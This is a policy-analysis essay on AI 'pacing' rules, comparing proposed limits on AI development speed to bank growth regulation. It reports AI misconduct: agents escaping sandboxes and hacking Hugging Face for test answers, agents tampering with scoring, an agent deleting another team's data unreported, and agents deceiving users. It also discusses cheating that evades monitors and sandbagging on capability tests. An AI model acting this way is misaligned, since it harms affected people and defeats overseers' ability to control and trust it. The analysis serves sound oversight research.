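### The closest match to loan growth

Research compute is the nearest equivalent to a bank's total assets. It is easy to count and hard to hide, but it covers everything the company does with its chips, harmless or not. Growth in total assets predicted poor returns at banks only because those assets included loans, and growth in research compute may likewise matter as a warning sign only because of the capability it produces.

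Loan growth measures the risky activity directly. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is the slope of a capability index, because the feared harms depend on what models can do. An index also includes gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms, which the other measures miss or can't estimate well. It is still a worse measure than a loan total. It can show that a developer is improving twice as fast as before, or twice as fast as a competitor, but not that it has grown by 30%. It also needs about a year of results to show a change in pace with any confidence. This delay may be acceptable, since loan growth over a single year also did little to predict bank returns.

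The supervisor would have to score unreleased models, because they can be well ahead of public ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one, or almost three months of progress at 29 points a year. The supervisor could use pretraining loss to detect a coming jump earlier, if it could see the test and nobody was using the result as a limit.

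## AI rules and proposals tied to the pace of progress

Most AI rules now in force apply once a model reaches a set size or level of ability, however quickly the developer got there. In 2026, however, interest grew quickly in "pacing the frontier", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as controlling when developers in a given country or region build AI above a specified level of capability. That July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would require.

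Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) divides methods of pacing AI development into input limits, which restrict resources such as compute; safety gates, which a developer has to pass before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Any of them could slow a developer down, but only a speed limit responds directly to the rate of progress. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety regulation. A speed limit could give lawmakers and cyberdefenders time to adapt without requiring models to pass any safety tests, and someone can support safety tests without wanting slower progress.

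### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute figure suggests, and the Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

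California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Companies that have trained a model above this threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

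When the compute for the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, a typical frontier developer would have taken about 17 to 20 months to go from the EU's threshold to California's. A developer that took six months would have taken on the same duties, only sooner.

Both laws can also miss fast progress that comes from better methods, which let Anthropic keep most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but whether the company must publish a report with a new model depends on how much compute went into that model.

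### Growth as a reason to test again

Two companies once promised to repeat their safety tests whenever their models had grown by a set amount. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

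Under such a rule, faster growth automatically brings more frequent tests:

months between tests = 12 × ln(multiple that triggers a test) ÷ ln(yearly growth multiple)

The first row of the table combines 4.5-fold growth in training compute with the central public estimate of efficiency gains, 2.8-fold a year. The second row is based on Anthropic's estimate of average growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024. The third is based on two years of that growth happening in one year.

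| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months between tests at fourfold | Months between tests at sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 times | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 35 times | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,225 times | 2.3 | 3.0 |

At ordinary rates of growth, Anthropic's three-month limit would have come first. The fourfold rule would have mattered only if effective compute had grown by more than 256 times a year. That makes it a sensible backstop against a sudden acceleration, although the company would have needed a reliable measure of effective compute to notice one.

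In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements made after training. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, uses calendar time instead, with a public risk report every three to six months. Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in February 2025 and now decides for itself what rate of progress is too fast. It said it might test more often, or adjust the score that sets off an alert, if the rate suggested that its safety margin had become too small.

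### Faster research as a danger threshold

The companies' policies also treat a speed-up in AI research as a danger in itself, because AI that accelerates its own development could advance faster than people can oversee it.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold at "dramatic acceleration". A model would reach this threshold if it caused effective compute at the frontier to grow as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Average growth was 35 times a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 times. The company would then have to strengthen its security and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

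By late 2026, crossing the 2024 threshold of two years of progress in one was no longer a remote possibility. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That resembles the threshold, but METR used different measures and a later baseline, so its finding doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. For the "Critical" level, the framework gives a leading and a lagging indicator:

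- The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.
- The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to last for several months.

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

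The lagging indicator could come very late. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that a generation now took four weeks, it would have built about three new generations by then. The threshold is also high. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points more than o1. That gain every four weeks would add up to about 85 points a year, twice the pace of Anthropic's three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026.

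Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets an acceleration threshold, reached when AI has helped make progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, but gives no figure. The 2024 version gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. A separate threshold covers AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI. At both thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft and reviews the safety case before using such models widely inside the company.

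All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached these thresholds, and they can rewrite the thresholds. SB 53 limits this freedom slightly. If a company includes a threshold in the framework it publishes under that law, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

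### Amodei's waiting period

In the first of his two pacing essays, from September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down even if nothing had yet gone badly wrong. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

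Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and fix them. His case for a growth limit therefore depends on companies using the time well.

The essay proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where such agreements would be legally difficult. In November Amodei followed it with an outline for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei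 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The company may lengthen the wait, and can still use the new model for safety and security research during it.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next generation would take 120 days of work with the old model, and the researchers keep using the old model during the wait. If the wait lasts w days and the new model then makes research s times as fast, the next generation takes

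w + (120 − w) ÷ s days.

| Effect of the new model on research | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait adds only a week to the time to the next generation, but if the model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait doubles that time. A waiting period therefore slows runaway progress more than ordinary progress, which it slows only a little. This fits Amodei's aim of stopping a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

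In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days before each would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, which is much closer to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

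Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly more capable". A developer might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, much as a bank can stay just under the threshold for extraordinary growth. The exemption for safety research would also be hard to apply in some cases, since work that makes a model more reliable may make it more capable too.

### The voluntary slowdowns of 2026

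Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says that six weeks is a lot when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

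OpenAI stopped before Anthropic did. In September one of its agents got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for training, and the company responded by pausing work on its strongest models, including tests of them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A failure of control triggered the pause, rather than the company's speed.

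These slowdowns show that leading developers can stop for weeks when they choose to, but no outsider could have made them stop or kept them from starting again. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead. That is a reason to have someone else set the limit, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

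### Limits that depend on safeguards

In a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki proposed and Kaplan criticized.

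This is a safety gate, although people often discuss it as a way of pacing AI. A company could advance as fast as it liked if it developed safeguards quickly, but it would have to stop if it failed to develop them, even if it had been moving slowly. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared, because otherwise careful companies would fall behind. Constantin points out that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

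Amodei wants the law to impose a similar condition. Ortutay reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". His outline is more specific about who would check. It includes mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and outside evaluators working inside each company.

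### The draft SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require limits on what goes into developing frontier models and a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

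Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, internally or externally. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies would also face civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger rules. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

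CAISI would probably find limits on inputs easier to apply than limits on capability growth, but Leicht warns that input limits are fairly easy to game. They can also fail without cheating, because better methods raise effective compute even if training compute stays the same.

The other weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic's internal scores kept rising at their recent rate of 29 points a year, its best model would gain more than 40 points in that time. That is nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out more than two years apart.

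Two other bills before Congress would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the companies.

### Enforcement and the closest bank rules

| Rule or proposal | Reacts to | Who measures | Who enforces | Binding in December 2026? | Closest bank rule |
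|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Level of training compute | Developer | European Commission | Yes | Size categories, such as the $10 billion line for simpler capital tests |
| SB 53 | Level of training compute, and revenue | Developer | California's attorney general | Yes | The same |
| Tests after fourfold or sixfold growth | Growth since the last test | Developer | Developer | No, and both companies have dropped the multiples | The FDIC's off-site reviews |
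| Research-acceleration thresholds | Mostly the rate of progress | Developer | Developer, and California in part | Mostly voluntary | The 1985 growth rule for savings and loans |
| Amodei's waiting period | Each significantly more capable model | Developer now; outside evaluators under the proposed law | Developer now; government under the proposed law | No | The 1985 rule's 30-day review |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Level of capability and of safeguards | Not settled | Not settled | No | The growth rule for undercapitalized banks |
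| SAFE AI Act's pace provision | Rate of capability growth, or inputs | Companies and government evaluators | Commerce Department | No, it is a draft | Regulators' power to limit growth at particular banks |

Like the 1985 rule, the research-acceleration thresholds impose stricter requirements in response to fast growth alone. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level goes further, but the company itself decides when it has reached that level and when it may continue.

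Amodei's waiting period is a looser match. An official could object to a lender's plan during the 30 days set by the 1985 rule, whereas Anthropic's 14-day period ends regardless of what anyone has learned about the new model.

Altman and Brockman's limits and Amodei's gate work much like the growth rule for undercapitalized banks, with safeguards in place of capital. But no one has a formula for how much safety a given level of capability requires. OpenAI's September pause was more like the cap on Wells Fargo. Both followed a failure of internal controls, though OpenAI imposed the pause on itself.

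Few of these proposals are presented as bank rules. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for having evaluators check that companies keep their promises, but not for the speed limit. Mehta's macro-prudential proposal borrows more directly from financial regulation, taking its name from the branch that protects the system as a whole. Its automatic safeguards are closer to charging a fast-growing bank more or examining it more often than to ordering it to stop growing.

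## Does the banking argument carry over to AI?

The case for watching a bank's growth rests on facts about banks that may not be true of AI developers. Rewritten for AI, it has five premises:

1. A supervisor can measure growth in the same way at every developer.
2. Developers differ enough in growth for an unusually fast one to stand out.
3. Developers that grow fast check their models less well.
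4. Harm follows growth after a delay that is long enough to act in.
5. Enough has gone wrong in the past to show how much growth is too much.

All five roughly hold for modern banks, yet growth is still only a modest warning sign there. They also concern growth only as a warning sign. A limit on growth needs its own justification, because it could fail as a remedy even if growth were a perfect warning sign.

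### Putting developers on one scale

Banks all report their loans in dollars, but the leading AI developers track their progress on their own capability indices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index among its measures of research output, along with lines of code changed and experiments run. Anthropic and Google each use a different index.

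Converting between these scales is harder than converting currencies. OpenAI's o1 scored 14 points more than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's public index and 15.5 more on Anthropic's version, a ratio of about 1.1. o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1 on the public index and 6.5 more on Anthropic's, a ratio of about 1.5. Part of that difference may be noise, but a supervisor couldn't safely compare one company's slope with another's.

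Tests also become less useful as models improve. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, so that setting can show little further growth (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). For the same issue of the *Brief*, Epoch AI tried to review eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. METR's researchers concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

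A supervisor with access to every developer's models could fix much of this by running the same private tests on all of them. In *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong post with the same main title as its report, OpenAI says it hopes that publishing such data will become the norm.

### Telling a fast developer from the rest

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the public index, the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first. Companies that stay this close for years must be growing at similar rates. By contrast, the fastest-growing quarter of US banks outgrew the slowest-growing quarter by 33 percentage points a year in the late 1990s.

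There are also too few developers for an outlier to mean much. In a group of n companies, none can be more than

(n − 1) ÷ √n

standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the group's average. With three companies the limit is 1.15. A rule that flagged any developer growing two standard deviations faster than average could therefore never flag one of three, however fast it grew, and would need at least six developers to work at all.

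Some outliers would result from the timing of releases. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a test report by the independent company Artificial Analysis, Argon scored 53 on the company's own index. Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. That is a gain of 23 points in seven months, or about 39 a year. But Google had also released a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Argon beat by only 12 points.

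Suppose two developers both improve by 20 points a year, but the first releases a model every three months and the second every nine. In a quarter when both release, the first developer's public score rises by 5 points and the second's by 15, so the second appears to be growing three times as fast. Scoring unreleased models would remove this distortion.

Developers that are catching up will also improve unusually fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If the leaders gain 14 points a year, a company six months behind trails by 7 points and would have to gain 21 to catch up within a year. A growth rule would flag that company first, even though others had already built everything it was building. That might not be a false alarm, since the capabilities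 would still be new to the company's safety staff.

For these reasons, it is better to compare a developer's growth with its own past growth than with that of its competitors. Evidence from banking gives this some support. When a Spanish bank grew faster than its own average, its problem loans later rose as a result.

### What a break from trend would look like

Google has already made this comparison for itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

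A single model above the trend line can't settle whether Google was right to call that steady progress. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows the total gain at that pace, at the same pace with a one-off jump of 7 points at the start, and at double the pace.

| Months after the change | No change | One-off jump | Doubled pace |
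|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

After three months, the doubled pace adds only 3.5 points to the usual gain, about half the width of the confidence interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score. After six months, the jump and the doubling give the same result, and they differ clearly only after about a year.

Epoch AI looks for a change of pace by fitting a straight line to the scores and comparing it with alternatives, such as lines that bend at one date and curves that steepen. This method works better in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated an acceleration to April 2024, but did so at least 19 months later, since its data included a model from November 2025. A break would be convincing if several models in a row scored further and further above the old line, on tests that had not become easier, and if no single cause,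 such as one unusually large training run, explained the rise.

By late November Google's account had changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains and faster launches (Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. The earlier and later accounts could both be true, because AI may have helped a great deal while other sources of progress slowed, or its effect may have come mostly after the October measurements. An outsider can't tell without the underlying scores.

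If more compute produced Argon's extra points, the gain should stop when the extra spending stops, whereas a gain from AI doing research could lead to further gains. But a model whose capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle is equally dangerous in both cases, so a supervisor shouldn't dismiss above-trend growth just because the company has an ordinary explanation for it.

### Testing under time pressure

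Fast growth at banks is worrying mainly because it tends to come with problems such as underpriced risk and too few people to check the loans. The best-known evidence of something similar in AI is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when earlier testers had had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

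Developers can also publish documentation after people have started using a model. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published in May 2025, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available, although people were already using the preview. Google may have tested the model just as thoroughly, but outsiders had less information about it during those weeks.

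The people who assess the whole field have trouble keeping up too. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, three leaders of the International AI Safety Report, explain why they published an early update instead of waiting for the next annual edition.

All this evidence has the same weakness that the Dallas Fed economists saw in the link between loan growth and losses. AI progress sped up and testing time shrank over the same years, and stronger competition could have caused both. To show that growth weakens checks, researchers would have to compare fast and slow developers in the same year, or the same developer in fast and slow periods. They would need figures such as the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, the number of people testing it, and the share of agents' actions that anyone reviews. A supervisor could require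 every developer to report these figures.

Rapid growth could still plausibly leave an AI developer with too few staff to evaluate its models thoroughly. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 300 staff-days and a company has 20 evaluators. They can work 500 staff-days in five weeks, but four separate releases in that time would need 1,200. The company could hire more people, reuse results from closely related models, automate the tests or do less testing.

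The main difference from banking is automation. A developer with a more capable model can use it to test and monitor other models, whereas a bank doesn't get better loan reviewers by lending faster. Evidence is needed to determine whether automated checks keep pace with growth, and the answer may vary between companies.

Companies with similarly capable models already make different choices about how to release them. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at carrying out cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. A supervisor could not have learned of this difference from a capability score or its growth rate.

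### What Gray Swan's cheating tests add

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

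| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world and cheated the least, so high capability doesn't have to mean bad behavior. But this example is about the level of capability, while the banking argument is about growth rates. A developer could reach a high level of capability slowly and carefully or in a careless rush.

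The table contains weak evidence about growth, and most of it counts against the premise. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, and its newest models have the lowest cheating rates. Google's cheating rate fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon while the company was releasing models at an unusual pace. The evidence is weak because it covers only two companies and one kind of test, and the Google models differ in more than age. Testing the idea properly would require following each developer through many releases and comparing changes in its growth with changes in its cheating rate.

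A model that cheats less often can still cause more harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about 79 times as often per run as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra would cheat more in total if people gave it 80 times as much work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says more capable models could cause more harm even at the same cheating rate, because their methods may be harder to detect and do more damage when they work (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

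AISI reached that view after finding that every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat without being prompted to. It counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task, and used another AI model to search the records for cheating. Because that monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The same problem would affect a growth study, since a fast-improving model that had only become better at hiding its cheating would look more honest.

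### Harm that comes during testing

A bank's bad loans take years to fail, but some AI incidents happened before the developer had finished testing. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)). In September another OpenAI agent escaped from a closed environment during training. Neither incident depended on a public release, so a growth trigger based on released models could not have given warning of them.

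Dangerous abilities can also appear abruptly. AISI built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). A supervisor who watched only this test would have seen results go from total failure to complete success. A general index might have risen more smoothly, but it would not have revealed the ability to attack networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)).

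How much use a warning is depends on a subtraction:

time left to prevent harm = delay from growth to harm − time needed to detect the growth − time needed to act

At Continental Illinois, three years of fast growth were visible more than four years before the run, which left enough time for even a slow supervisor to act. Amodei, by contrast, thought 6 to 12 months might separate the AI agents of September 2026 from ones that could do catastrophic damage. If a supervisor needs about a year of scores to confirm a faster trend, it would have no time left to act. Pretraining loss and internal scores could speed up detection. Acting on less certain evidence could also save time, but it would cause more false alarms.

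Not all AI harm will come this fast. Faulty code that an agent writes today might sit unnoticed in a hospital's software for years, much like a bad loan. Misuse can also lag behind the frontier. The best downloadable models score about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so defenders have roughly half a year between when a cyber capability first appears and when it is widely available without safeguards. Growth at the frontier is therefore a leading indicator of that harm.

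Incidents during testing are often better warnings than growth. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people, 18 of them from METR's own capability tests. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Such an incident reveals an actual weakness to a supervisor, as a bad loan file does, whereas a growth rate only suggests where to look.

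### A few dozen developer-years

American banks have failed often enough for researchers to study what preceded the failures. Correia and colleagues report that 13% of the commercial banks that existed between 1935 and 2023 failed. The modern estimates use about 590,000 bank-years (a bank-year is one bank observed for one year). The average failure rate of 0.34% a year implies about 2,000 failures in that data. Even with this much data, estimates of the extra risk at the fastest-growing banks are imprecise.

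Eight leading AI developers, followed for the four years since the release of ChatGPT, give 32 developer-years. None of them has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that supervisors fear most. If the chance of one were p per developer per year, and constant, the chance of seeing none so far would be

(1 − p)³²

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of almost nothing and with a yearly risk of 8%. It certainly can't show whether the risk is higher for fast growers. At the failure rate of banks, eight developers would take about 370 years to produce ten failures.

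Smaller incidents are more common, but hard to use for this purpose. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and most describe trouble for a single user rather than a failure by the developer as a whole. Complaint counts also grow with use. If a developer's customers double the work they give its agents and the agents misbehave 30% less often, complaints still rise by 40%, which could be mistaken for evidence that growth had made the agents worse.

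For now, any numerical growth threshold for AI would be a guess. Better incident data would help regulators set one, especially if developers reported the number of tasks along with the number of failures. Regulators can use a guessed threshold if exceeding it leads only to another round of tests, but stopping a company's work on that basis is much harder to justify.

### What a pause could achieve

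The simplest reason to stop a weak bank from growing is that growth dilutes its capital, whatever it does with the money. This reason doesn't carry over to AI developers, because growth doesn't dilute their safety measures. A filter that blocks requests for weapons designs works as well for ten million users as for one million, although a stronger model or a cleverer attacker may get around it.

Human oversight does become diluted. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and people review 1,000 of them, or 10%. If the agents triple their work and people still review only 1,000 actions, the share falls to 3.3%. This share is the nearest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio, though it doesn't measure how good the reviews are.

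Rapid growth can also leave a developer too little time to build safeguards. If a developer produces a new generation of models every four months, but its safety team needs six months to build safeguards for each generation and works on one at a time, the team falls another two months behind with each generation.

| Generation | Model ready | Safeguards ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
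| 2 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

A six-month pause after the third generation would close the gap, but it would start to grow again with the next model unless the company slowed to one generation every six months or learned to build safeguards in four months.

A bank that stops growing recovers almost automatically, because its profits add to its capital, but a developer that pauses becomes safer only if its staff use the time well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to another statement, whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, society "may need the option to buy time"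 to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints the statement in a newsletter.

### Rivals, loopholes and the restart

If one developer stops, its competitors probably won't. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's six-week delay is worth only about 1.6 points, but the leading companies are so close together that this could decide who is ahead. The statement that Clark reprints concedes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a strong objection to a general slowdown by one company, since others would soon build much the same models. The usual reply is that the rule should apply to everyone at the frontier, which requires governments to agree on it and check that it works.

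The objection is weaker when a particular developer has lost control of its agents, because stopping that company prevents its next accident even if others continue. Similarly, regulators freeze a weak bank to keep it from adding to its losses, without expecting total lending in the country to fall.

Developers might also move their work to whatever the limit doesn't measure. A cap on large training runs would push them towards reinforcement learning, better data or many smaller runs. Supervisors could respond by capping all research compute, or by limiting the capability of the finished model. But a limit on capability gives a company a reason to let its model do badly on the tests, so evaluators would need enough access to detect this. The 1985 savings and loan rule let officials disregard transactions designed to evade the limit. AI supervisors would need similar discretion, because nobody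 can list every loophole in advance.

A pause could also make progress less predictable once training restarts. If the pause covers only training, researchers will keep having ideas and chips will keep arriving. Six months of stored-up progress would be worth about 7 points, and the first model after the pause might contain all of it. Society would then face one large step instead of several small ones. The LessWrong user gw thinks roughly this happened at OpenAI in 2026, after a long spell of trouble with pretraining.

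US banking law addresses this problem by letting an undercapitalized bank grow again only if regulators have accepted its plan, the growth is in line with that plan, and its capital ratio keeps rising. An AI developer could likewise restart in stages, with a limit on how far each new model may go beyond the last and a fresh set of tests before the next stage. This would slow the developer for longer than the pause itself, and supporters of a pause should count the extra delay among its drawbacks.

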